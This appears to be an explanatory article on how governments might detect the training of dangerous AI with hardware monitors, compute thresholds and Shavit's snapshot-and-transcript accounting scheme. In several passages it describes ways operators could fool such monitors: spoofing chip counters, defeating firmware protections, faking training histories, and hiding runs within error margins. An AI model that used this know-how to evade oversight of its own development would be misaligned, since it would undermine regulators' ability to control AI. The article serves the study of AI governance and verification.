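# Detecting dangerous AI software on general-purpose computers

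## What a monitor can observe on a computer

Detecting dangerous AI software means determining whether a computer is building or running an AI system that could do serious harm. Some researchers in AI governance, the study of rules that states and companies might set for AI, propose that governments restrict or ban certain kinds of AI development. Such rules are hard to enforce if nobody can detect violations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even rival states might accept limits, but that a state may refuse to hold back if it cannot trust the others to do the same.

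One proposal is to put monitors in the computers themselves. A monitor here is any device or program that observes a computer and reports what kind of work it is doing. Monitors look for things their makers have described, but the AI system that a ban should prevent does not exist yet. Proposed solutions include watching for very large computations, letting computers run only approved software, and testing each new generation of AI to learn how to recognize danger. How well any of these can work depends first on what a monitor can measure.

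### One machine, any program

A general-purpose computer can run any program its user gives it. Its circuits carry out a small set of basic instructions, such as adding two numbers, copying a number, or jumping to another instruction if a result is zero. A program is a long list of these instructions, stored in memory as numbers alongside the data it works on. The user can change what the computer does by loading a new program, without changing the circuits.

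A monitor can infer little about a computer's use from its hardware. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, makes some GPUs for video games, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions customers who bought large numbers of these and linked them together to train AI. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used Nvidia GPUs to train AI models, render images, mine cryptocurrency and simulate the motion of bodies under gravity.

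An AI model is also data. It consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. A disk stores weights, programs and letters alike as strings of ones and zeros, which anyone can copy, rename or send in the same way. O'Gara and colleagues give this as a reason to watch chips rather than files, since data and algorithms spread freely while a chip is a physical object in one place.

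### Training, inference and the size of a run

Developers produce the weights by training, a computation that adjusts them step by step. A language model, for example, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In the forward pass of a training step, the chips convert a batch of text into numbers and multiply these by the weights, layer by layer, to predict each next token. They then measure the error by comparing the predictions with the actual tokens. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers and calculate, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. The weight update then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A large training run repeats this step a great many times.

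Inference is the use of a trained model to produce outputs, such as answers to a customer's questions. It needs only the forward pass, whereas training also updates the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) build on this difference in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They find the weight update especially recognisable because the chip then spends more time moving numbers in and out of memory than calculating, and its electrical activity briefly drops.

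Researchers count the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In the forward pass each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, as Rahman and Tajdari note, so it adds four. The update happens once per batch and adds little. This gives a rule of thumb, in which "parameters" means the number of weights:

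training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the European Commission's guidelines for providers of AI models, in which a language model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission puts the training compute at about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion.

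That calculation needs facts that only the developer has. *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, by the law firm BCLP, explains that the guidelines also allow an estimate based on chip use. In PPC Land's example, a model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 490 trillion operations per second on each chip. An outsider who knew the number of chips and hours could make the same estimate, but any error in guessing how hard the chips were working would produce the same percentage error in the total. The smaller model in the two examples used nearly nine times as much computation as the larger one, so a finished model's size is a poor guide to the computation used to make it.

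### Where a monitor can sit

In general, the closer a monitor is to the computation, the more it can record, but the more control the computer's operator has over the monitor. An inspector can own a monitor that is farther away.

The operating system is the program that starts other programs and allocates memory and chips to them. A monitor at this level has access to almost everything, including the code, the files and the name of the user's account. But it is ordinary software, and whoever administers the machine can alter or replace it. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish the cloud tenant, who rents chips and has no control over the host's operating system, from the operator, who owns the hardware and controls all the software on it. A cloud company can therefore use such a monitor to watch a tenant, but it is much less useful to a regulator who suspects the cloud company itself. Cloud companies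 already keep useful billing records, such as the type of chip and the hours of use, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that each company's records cover only its own services and leave out machines that firms run on their own premises.

Firmware is the low-level code that runs on the chip and other components, below the operating system. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that firmware is harder to replace than other software because a device with secure boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Some devices also block a return to older versions. Firmware could in principle log what the chip computes, and on which data. But secure boot does not withstand every physical attack, and Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers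 with small budgets got past the security features of leading companies. Relying on firmware also means trusting the manufacturer, which signs the firmware and usually keeps the chip's design secret. This is a problem for a state that does not trust the country the chip came from.

Chips also keep counters of their own activity. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic into and out of the chip. Reading them does not measurably slow the work, and they contain no code, weights or training data, so a company can share them without revealing its secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp think the weak point is that software under the operator's control reads the counters and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari accept this. Against an operator who owns the chips,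 their results hold only if some hardware protection stops the owner from switching off or changing the readings. They treat building that protection as a separate problem and leave it open.

A monitor can also measure the current in the cable that feeds the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cables of a single GPU and sampled it ten million times a second. The coil gives only one signal, compared with nine from the counters, but that signal is detailed enough to show the phases of a training step. The inspector owns the coil, so an operator who cannot touch it can change the reading only by changing the work on the chip. This method requires physical access, because someone has to install the coil, protect it from tampering and probably keep a continuous presence on the site.

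A tap on a network link copies the data that pass between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how a tap on a data centre's outer link captures what enters and leaves the building, while taps on the inner links can capture the arrays of numbers that the chips exchange as they compute. The volume of traffic can also help distinguish training from inference. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), large-scale training joins thousands of chips by fast connections, while efficient inference needs groups of a few dozen to perhaps a few hundred, with very little traffic between groups. To read the contents, the inspector needs unencrypted traffic or the operator's key. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping every link between chips would require new hardware next to the chips. Neither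 side has much reason to trust a tap built by the other, because the operator fears espionage and the inspector fears a tampered-with device, so Baker and colleagues suggest designs that both have examined.

The most distant place to observe a computer is the electricity meter of its rack or of the whole building. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results about once a second, so the power draw of the whole group rises and falls in the same cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a meter taking at least two readings a second could detect this cycle. An inspector could fit such a meter to the incoming cable and secure it against tampering by the operator. However, the meter detects "a periodic schedule, not training itself", so other loads with a similar cycle also trigger it.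 The power readings came from a mathematical model of a data centre, and the paper reports no test on a real one of that size.

### Five questions about a computer

An inspector might want to know five things about a workload, which is the work that a chip or group of chips does over some period. From easiest to hardest to determine, they are whether the workload is AI, whether it is training, how large it is, which model it involves, and whether it is dangerous.

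AI work consists mostly of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, and Ansari cites the share of such operations among all instructions as one sign of it. Ansari argues that total electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, all of which can keep a large computer busy for weeks. Counters on the chip and coils on its cable provide more detail.

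To recognise training, a monitor has to detect traces of the backward pass and the weight update. Rahman and Tajdari do this with a workload classifier, a program that infers from measurements which kind of workload is running. Gargiulo and Kulp do the same. Each group fitted its classifier to recordings it had labelled, and reports accuracy above 95% on its main collection of recordings.

The size of a training run takes longer to establish. Five seconds of current measurements from one cable may show that a chip is training something, but the chip could be running a student's exercise or be one of ten thousand in a run that lasts for months. The inspector has to keep measuring, work out which chips belong to the same run, and add up their operations. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors estimate the total from power and similar measurements, then compare it with what the operator's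 reported work should have needed. They expect the estimate to be imprecise, so a small amount of unreported work could fall within the margin of error and go undetected. A rough total may still be good enough for a rule that applies only above a certain amount of computation (a compute threshold), at least for runs well above or below that amount.

Instruments of this kind give only broad categories, so they cannot identify which model is running. Baker and colleagues call the information from workload classification "too coarse-grained" to verify rules about particular kinds of development. To verify such rules, an inspector needs access to the weights or a declared workload, meaning work that the operator has reported in advance or logged for checking. The declaration would include the weights, the data and the code. Inspectors could then rerun randomly chosen parts of the training on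 chips they trust and check whether the results approximately match the operator's claims.

However, physical measurements can reveal some information about a model's identity. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers recovered the structure of neural networks, and even weights, from physical emissions such as magnetic fields. But a monitor that extracted weights would take secrets that operators want to keep from inspectors, and it would have to work on far larger systems than a single chip under study.

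No physical signal shows whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a company trains two models of the same design on the same amount of text, one on cookery books and the other on papers about viruses. The formula gives both runs the same number of FLOP. The chips carry out nearly the same operations in nearly the same order, so there is no reason to expect the current in the cable to show which is which. The danger depends on what the finished model can do and how people use it. Baker and colleagues concede that a technical rule, such as a limit on FLOP or on a test score, may fail to capture the harm it was meant to prevent, so even complete access to the model does not remove the problem. A monitor always measures a proxy, meaning something measurable that inspectors watch in place of the danger.

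### Denylists, allowlists and anomaly detection

Besides measurements, an inspector needs a rule for when to act. The rule can be based on what is forbidden or on what is permitted.

A denylist blocks anything that matches a description of something forbidden and permits everything else. Airport security uses one when it bans knives and fireworks from hand luggage. An allowlist permits only what someone has approved, just as a wedding guest list excludes even harmless strangers. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unfamiliar. A bank does this when it queries a card payment from a country where the customer has never shopped. The bank has only a record of what the customer usually does, not a description of the fraud it is looking for, so the payment it flags may be honest.

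A classifier that has learned from examples of training can enforce a denylist. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used the same kind of coil for anomaly detection. He recorded a GPU's current while it did only declared work (in his experiment, reading prompts, generating text or idling) and fitted a program to flag anything that did not resemble those recordings. The program needed no examples of forbidden training, but it did need a complete record of the permitted work, because it could also flag harmless work missing from the recordings. When the recordings left out the idle state, the program flagged 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

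## The case that danger cannot be described in advance

A denylist works for knives at an airport because everyone knows what a knife looks like. Nobody can give a monitor a similar description of an AI system that no one has built. The objection to using denylists against dangerous AI has three premises:

1. To block dangerous programs and permit the rest, a monitor needs an observable property that dangerous programs have and permitted ones lack.
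2. Nobody knows such a property for AI systems that do not exist yet.
3. The only way to learn it is to study a dangerous system, and the first one may do irreversible harm before anyone has finished studying it.

If all three are true, no monitor can be ready for the first dangerous system, because inspectors need a description of the system to prevent it and cannot write one until the system exists.

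Supporters of each main monitoring proposal reject one of these premises. People who would watch for large training runs think they already know a usable property, the amount of computation used in training. They believe any dangerous system will need an enormous amount, which a monitor can measure without knowing what the system will do. Supporters of an allowlist think a monitor doesn't need a description of danger, because it would only have to recognise approved programs. Researchers who would test each new generation of models think weaker models can reveal the property, because they expect those models to show early forms of dangerous abilities.

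### Russell's admission

Stuart Russell, who supports strict regulation, wrote in his 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*) that nobody knew a useful criterion that would prohibit "just those systems that present an existential risk", meaning a risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. He added that nobody could define the precursors either, meaning systems whose further development could lead to such a risk.

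Governments that cannot watch every bomb-maker can still control the ingredients of explosives, because chemists know which ingredients matter. The same approach would not work for AI because, as Russell points out, nobody can tell which precursors will lead to a dangerous system. Those precursors are presumably earlier AI systems, including some that people already use at work.

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, attributes the difficulty to how developers now build AI. Engineers used to assemble AI systems from parts they understood, and they could usually predict whether a design change would improve the result. In deep learning, the method behind today's language models, training sets billions of weights through quintillions of small changes. Engineers can inspect every weight and still not know how the network works. For the same reason, Russell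 thinks regulators cannot yet require developers to follow an approved safe design, as they do for nuclear power stations.

Later work suggests that this is still true. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises against relying on current model tests to verify how an AI system will behave, partly because they cannot measure what a model is inclined to do. Interpretability research tries to work out from a network's internal numbers how it produces its outputs. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) judge that its methods do not yet yield conclusive evidence that AI experts in general would accept.

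Russell also gives two examples of how badly people describe technology that does not exist yet. The European Union had to write a new section of its AI Act for large language models, because lawmakers had not considered them when drafting the law. In a speech on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction that day. Russell tells the story to warn against betting that progress will be slow, but it also applies to denylists, because a list of dangerous nuclear equipment written by Rutherford that week would not have included a reactor.

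### Bans defined by their outcome

Lawmakers cannot avoid the problem by naming the result they fear. A law against any AI system that leads to human extinction, for example, would cover the right systems, but no court could enforce it because no system would violate it until everyone was dead. A law against systems that "could lead to human extinction" could apply earlier, but a prosecutor would have to show that a particular system could do this, which requires the description of dangerous systems that nobody has.

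Laws usually deal with future harm by forbidding an earlier step. Driving with too much alcohol in the blood is an offence even if the driver hits no one. EU regulators can fine a company for poor data security before anyone has stolen the data. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites, uses thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, each roughly the amount that might be enough for one bomb. In each case people already understood how the earlier step leads to the harm. Road accidents had shown the effect of alcohol, and physicists could calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs.

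One objection is that the law often works with vague terms. Courts convict people of murder even though the charge depends on intent, which nobody can observe directly. A vague ban on trying to build dangerously capable AI might likewise do some good. Many researchers want to publish their work and have it approved of by others, so making a field illegal would probably drive some of them out even if the police seldom caught anyone.

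This is a fair defence of vague laws, but it does not help much with monitoring. A court can spend months hearing witnesses in a single case, but a monitor has to sort thousands of workloads while they run, so it needs a test it can apply to power readings or counters on a chip. Vague wording also suits companies that want to stay just inside the law. Multinationals already do this with tax, and their lawyers would look for similar gaps in a ban on AI.

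### What computability theory proves

The stronger claim that mathematics rules out a perfect detector of dangerous programs is correct, but narrower than it sounds. It builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this question correctly for every program.

David Evans explains the proof in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017). Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether a program will stop. A programmer could then write another program, C, that runs H on C's own code, loops forever if H predicts that C will stop, and stops if H predicts that C will run forever. H is wrong about C in both cases, so H cannot exist.

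In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, if some programs show a behaviour and others do not, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program shows it. The theorem does not cover questions about the text of a program, such as whether it contains the word "if", which a computer can easily check.

The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a perfect detector would also solve the halting problem. Let X be the dangerous behaviour. Evans uses the behaviour of a computer virus, which he defines as a program that copies its own code into another program. Suppose that a detector D can read any program and always reports correctly whether it would do X. Now take any program P and build a new program Q from it:

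Q = run P in isolation, then do X

The isolation ensures that nothing P does counts as X. In Evans's version, P can write only to temporary copies of files, which the computer deletes afterwards. If P eventually stops, Q moves on to its second step and does X. If P runs forever, Q never reaches that step. Therefore:

D reports that Q does X exactly when P halts

Anyone who had D could find out whether any given program halts by building Q and giving it to D. Turing showed that this is impossible, so D cannot exist.

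Fred Cohen, who pioneered the formal study of computer viruses, reached the same conclusion for viruses more directly in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). He imagined a program that runs the virus detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the detector reports. The detector is wrong either way, because the program infects nothing if it is reported as a virus and infects other programs if it is reported as harmless.

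Cohen also considered detectors that watch what a program does instead of reading its code. Viruses are hard to detect this way because they use the same operating system services as ordinary programs. Cohen pointed out that a compiler, which turns code written by people into code a machine can run, fits his definition of a virus when it produces a new version of itself, although programmers do this for good reasons. An AI monitor has a similar difficulty, because training a dangerous model and training a harmless one involve nearly the same operations.

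### What it leaves open

These proofs show only that no detector can be right about every program. Evans stresses that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. It could also completely avoid either missed viruses or false alarms. A useless detector can do this by flagging every program or none, but some useful detectors do it too. In some programming languages, for instance, a checker rejects every program that might mix up certain kinds of data, such as text and numbers. Programmers tolerate that it also rejects some programs that would have run correctly.

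The proofs also apply to programs in general, but questions about restricted classes of program can be decidable, meaning that a computer can always answer them correctly. For example, a program that never jumps back to an earlier instruction always stops. A single step of a language model also always ends because, as Russell describes it, the model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before producing an output. The computation may never end once someone lets the model run in a loop, keep notes and start other programs.

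Even a decidable question can take too long to answer. Every real computer has a finite memory, so in theory one could determine whether a program halts by running it until it stops or the computer returns to an earlier state, after which it will repeat forever. Evans considers a very simple computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which can be in 2^131,072 different states. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the method is impractical.

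Another option is to require programmers to prove that their programs are safe. An inspector who cannot analyse every possible program can still reject any that comes without a proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Russell builds on this when he proposes hardware that checks software before running it.

Computability theory supports the circularity argument less than it appears to. Both proofs start from an exact definition of the forbidden behaviour, such as copying code into another program, and show that nobody can detect it perfectly. Dangerous AI poses an earlier problem, because nobody has an exact definition of it. For malicious software, Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that watches programs as they run and blocks malicious actions could not be perfect. He thinks the hard part is defining "malicious" precisely enough to stop harmful actions and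 allow useful ones. A program that replaces the advertisements on web pages could be an attack or an ad blocker that the user chose to install.

### Antivirus software and its first victims

For decades, antivirus companies have worked within the limits set by Cohen's result. Their basic tool is the signature, a pattern that analysts find in a captured virus and scanners then look for in other files. In Cohen's example, every copy of a virus has the number 1234567 in its first line, so the computer can refuse to run any file that starts with that number. He concluded that a scheme can be designed to detect any particular virus, but that no scheme can detect them all.

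Analysts can write a signature only after a virus has infected someone and a sample has reached them. To catch viruses they have not seen, antivirus companies add heuristics, which are looser rules based on what earlier viruses had in common. Cohen suggested something like this in 1984. A monitor could report events that are rare in normal use once they pass some threshold, but its users would have to accept some false alarms and some missed viruses. According to Evans, companies still make this trade-off, since customers dislike false alarms as well as infections.

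Antivirus software works well enough for two reasons. The first victims of a virus may lose their files, but analysts learn from the attack and protect everyone else. Antivirus companies also have huge collections of old viruses on which to base their heuristics. A monitor meant to detect AI that could end human control has no such collection to draw on, and if the first case is irreversible, analysts won't be able to use it to protect anyone else.

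How much this comparison counts against AI monitoring depends on what the first serious failure looks like. If the damage is expensive but recoverable, as in a virus outbreak, inspectors could learn from it as antivirus companies do. The circularity argument assumes that the first dangerous system may do irreversible harm. That assumption is hard to test, but a ban exists because its supporters take the possibility seriously.

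### Missiles that inspectors could measure

Arms inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty knew what they were looking for. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The treaty text, published with an official history in the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), lists the existing missiles by name, including the Soviet SS-20. When they signed, the two governments also exchanged data on the number, location and technical characteristics of everything the treaty limited.

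Inspectors could then check these data against the missiles. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* gave each side the right to weigh and measure every item on the list. It specified that the SS-20's launch vehicle had six axles, so that inspectors at the factory that used to make it could tell it from other vehicles. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles.

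A harder case was the factory at Votkinsk, which had made both the SS-20 and the SS-25, a missile that the treaty allowed. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, American inspectors had to be sure that nobody was hiding an SS-20 inside a slightly larger SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz explain that the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, which gave off different patterns of neutrons, so experts developed a detector that could tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz call the two missiles "externally identical", which seems to be an exaggeration, since the State Department's history mentions only a stage that was "outwardly similar" and The Moscow Times describes a difference in size.

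Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has relied on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that nothing comparable can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says more simply that software leaves nothing to weigh or count. This is true of a model's behaviour, though not of the chips that run it. But measuring a chip shows only what kind of work it is doing, whereas the neutron detector measured exactly what inspectors needed to know under the treaty.

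Inspectors do not always need an existing specimen. The INF Treaty defined the forbidden missiles by their range and prohibited the two countries from having any in the future, so it covered missiles that no one had designed yet. The negotiators could write this rule because they understood what made the missiles a threat. An SS-20 had a range of about 5,000 km, enough to reach Western Europe from Soviet territory, and any future missile with that range could do the same. For AI, the main thing missing may be an understanding of which measurable quantity makes a system dangerous. Studying a specimen is one way to get this understanding, but missile engineers could get it from physics.

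### A computer that runs every program but one

Even if someone found a perfect description of dangerous AI, it would still be difficult to make computers that won't run it. The novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) explained why in his talk *The Coming War on General Computation*, using the fight over copyright as his main example.

Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except a prohibited one. He compared computers to wheels. Bank robbers escape in cars, but nobody asks lawmakers to fix this by changing the wheel, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. A law can ban hands-free phones in cars, since a car without the phone is still a car. In his view, lawmakers tend to mistake a program for a feature like the phone, which the manufacturer can leave out.

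He said the closest thing is "a computer with spyware", which enforces someone else's rules against its owner's wishes. His example was Sony, which put hidden software on six million music CDs. When a customer played the CD on a computer, the software installed itself and blocked attempts to read the music files. It also made the operating system misreport which programs were running, so that the owner would not notice the software.

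Doctorow objects that monitoring turns people's computers against them. He does not claim that it is impossible, but he says it fails because skilled users find ways around it and share them. Copyright holders have had little success despite knowing exactly which songs and films they wanted to protect. Someone monitoring computers for dangerous AI would also face users who get around the monitoring, and would have no exact description of what to look for.

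Dangerous AI may be easier to control than copyrighted material if training it takes thousands of specialised chips, because inspectors would have far fewer owners to deal with. Copyright holders had to control the home computers of the general public, and a single unprotected copy could spread to everyone. But this advantage applies only to training. Once a finished model leaks, it can be copied like any other file, and Russell considers it essentially impossible to police the spread of software.

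### An imperfect description may be enough

The best reply to the circularity argument is that the description does not have to be exact. Russell wrote that no known criterion would prohibit *just* the dangerous systems, but a government might settle for one that also prohibits many harmless ones. The INF Treaty similarly defined the forbidden missiles by their range, without mentioning nuclear warheads, so the two countries also gave up missiles with conventional explosives. This broader rule was much easier to check than one limited to nuclear missiles would have been.

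People can be sure that a spreadsheet program from 2010 is not a dangerous AI system even if they do not know what one looks like. Regulators could therefore start by banning everything that is not clearly safe, and narrow the ban as researchers learn more. In the meantime, the ban would make some useful and harmless work illegal, and companies would have good reason to complain.

Missed detections are more serious than false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attempts to build a dangerous system, and ten groups try independently. The chance that it catches all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A 90% detection rate would be excellent for most crimes, but here a single miss could be enough to cause disaster. However, a monitor can also deter attempts. A company that expects a 90% chance of losing a training run worth billions of dollars will probably not start it. Even a monitor that eventually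 fails may delay the first dangerous system by some years, which would give researchers more time to find a better description of danger.

The reply is therefore most convincing for descriptions so broad that they miss very little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, shows how broad a description can be. To prevent AI systems far more capable than humans, it would move every group of connected AI chips above a small size, along with the vast majority of all AI chips, into facilities that inspectors monitor. Inspectors would not have to recognise a dangerous system, only a chip, which they can do just as they could recognise an SS-20. The approach depends only on the assumption that nobody can build such a system without many chips.

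## The case for monitoring large training runs instead

People who favor monitoring large training runs claim to know how someone would have to build a dangerous AI system, but not what the system would look like.

### Why size might be enough

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes that the only known way to make AI that outperforms human experts at most intellectual tasks is to train neural networks with enormous amounts of computation. Such training is difficult and expensive, so the world could avoid creating this kind of AI by not doing it.

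Aguirre gives three reasons for limiting computation before trying to limit capabilities or risks directly. Models trained with more computation have reliably been more capable. Computation is easy to count and audit once there are rules for counting it. Large amounts of it are also scarce, because ASML alone makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of those chips.

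In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make a similar case. They call computing power detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that governments can find it, deny it to people and measure it. Ansari agrees, and adds that a model's capabilities and its training data have none of these properties to the same degree. But he complains that policy proposals tend to assume, without showing, that the necessary monitoring technology will work.

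Monitoring large training runs would leave out most computer owners, whose machines are far too slow for such runs. Aguirre cites an estimate that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A top gaming card of the same year could do about 330 trillion operations a second, so it would have needed roughly a thousand years to reach even 10²⁵. Many useful specialised systems also take far less computation to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about one hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

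Supporters disagree about what should happen to a run that is too large. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, and Leonie Koessler treat a compute threshold as an initial filter. The filter can be crude because regulators go on to examine the models it picks out. Aguirre wants a ban. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a later essay, he proposes a worldwide cap that would start at 10²⁷ FLOP for training, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model. Under a ban, nobody examines the runs below the cap, so the cap alone determines which runs are allowed. Aguirre himself describes computation as "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk".

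The most detailed plan for enforcing such rules is Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model. Shavit accepts that danger is hard to detect from hardware. He compares the problem to monitoring uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, depending on how long they run and how they are connected. Inspectors have still been able to check nuclear sites for more than fifty years.

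Shavit proposes monitoring only the specialised chips in data centres, which differ from gaming cards mainly in how fast they exchange data with each other. An Nvidia H100 could send 900 gigabytes a second to other chips, compared with 64 for the best gaming card of the time. He does not try to control what people do with finished models, because that would mean policing citizens' use of their own computers, which he considers unacceptable.

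The argument from scale depends on large-scale training remaining necessary. Shavit reports that researchers disagree intensely about whether it will, and Aguirre concedes that someone might one day get the same result by connecting many smaller networks, or with ordinary code and no neural network. The amount of computation needed for a given ability also falls as methods improve. The argument therefore applies to the methods people know today. It still answers the circularity argument, because a government can observe those methods without waiting for a dangerous system to study.

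### How the design works

In Shavit's design, a developer accounts for what its chips did, because it cannot directly prove that it never trained a forbidden model. A forbidden run would then appear either as a gap in the account or as an entry that breaks the rules. The design requires measures on the chip, in the data centre and in the supply chain.

The firmware on each chip takes snapshots of the model's weights at random moments, because an owner who knew the timing in advance could prepare for it. A large model has too many weights for one chip's memory, so each chip holds a part of them and updates that part at every training step. To take a snapshot, the firmware pauses the chip and copies its part into storage that the owner controls. It also calculates a hash, a short code that would be different if anyone changed a single number in the copy. The firmware keeps the hash where the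 owner cannot alter it, or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.

Inspectors then visit a random selection of chips, or have them brought to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number to confirm that it is the one they chose and that the owner has not secretly sold it. They read the stored hashes and look for signs that someone has tampered with the firmware's protections. Shavit assumes that a determined government could defeat those protections, but he expects most attacks to damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later examination.

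An inspector can learn almost nothing from a snapshot of part of a model alone, so the developer has to keep what Shavit calls a training transcript in the data centre. It contains the code and settings of the run, the training data in the order in which the model received them, and copies of the full weights saved at regular intervals. For every hash, the developer must produce a transcript of the training that led to the hashed weights. Because a snapshot consists of millions or billions of numbers, Shavit thinks it plausible that it would be very hard to invent a different training history that ends in exactly the same ones.

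To check a transcript, the inspector picks some of its segments, repeats the training steps from the saved weights at the start of each, and compares the result with the next saved copy. The two should match closely but not perfectly, because small variations in the hardware make even an honest rerun differ slightly. The check runs on a group of chips that both sides trust and that is disconnected from the outside world. The inspector learns whether the developer passed but never sees the weights or the data.

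Shavit adds two precautions. Every run must begin from random weights that the inspector can reproduce, so a developer can't present the continuation of a long run as a short new one. The developer could also have its chips log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, which would commit it to a training history before it knows which weights the snapshots will capture.

The transcript check is the least finished part of the design. It builds on methods for proving who trained a model, and other researchers have found ways to fool some of those. Shavit's task is harder because a cheating developer knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more on faking a record than on the training. He leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. In the meantime, he suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency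 does, so that a developer must hand over its transcript without knowing how they will examine it.

The third set of measures deals with chips that inspectors don't know about. Governments would keep a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. If a chip went missing on its way to the final owner, the company that last held it would be responsible. Chips already sold without the necessary security features would remain a gap.

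Shavit's design has to distinguish training from other work, even though it does not have to recognise danger, so inspectors need to look for more than size. People also use data-centre chips for work such as climate modelling, which has no weights to record, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to tell that a chip was not training. He would therefore exempt some chips from the logging rules until someone found a way. In the meantime, inspectors could give assurances only about the chips that an owner had agreed to let them monitor. Researchers have since built classifiers that identify training workloads with high accuracy in the laboratory.

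### Rules that the record can answer

With a genuine transcript, an inspector can determine how much computation the training used, whether the data included code for breaking into computers, what share of the training was reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error), and how the finished model scores on agreed tests. Shavit's example of a rule combining such facts is that a model trained with more than X FLOP of reinforcement learning on writing code must not score above Y on test Z.

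A rule has to refer to quantities recorded in the training transcript, because the inspector has nothing else to check it against. If a treaty prohibited models "capable of escaping human control", an inspector with the full transcript still could not tell whether the developer had complied, since no entry records that property. If the treaty prohibited training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the inspector could calculate the run's total from the transcript and compare it with the limit.

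The people who write the rule still have to choose X, Y and Z. Shavit thinks these choices should reflect the abilities a model would end up with, but he notes that researchers cannot yet reliably predict those abilities from the size of a run. The rule's writers, rather than the monitor, therefore have to describe what is dangerous. Like the negotiators of the INF Treaty, they can choose a limit that also prohibits harmless cases.

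An inspector can also add up FLOP while a run is still going on, whereas a rule about test scores can't be applied until there is a model to test. In his calculations, Shavit aims to catch a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, which would be quick for an arms treaty but possibly too late for a model that does irreversible harm. He suggests that inspectors who want to intervene earlier set their threshold at a fraction of the real limit and sample chips continuously. Aguirre instead proposes that a large cluster could continue a computation only as long as a remote custodian, such as the chip's manufacturer, kept approving the next portion of it.

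### How many snapshots an inspector must check

Inspectors do not have to look at every snapshot, since one from a hidden run is enough to expose it. Let f be the fraction of all snapshots that come from the hidden run. A snapshot chosen at random misses the run with probability 1 − f, and s snapshots all miss it with probability (1 − f)^s. Therefore:

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − f)^s

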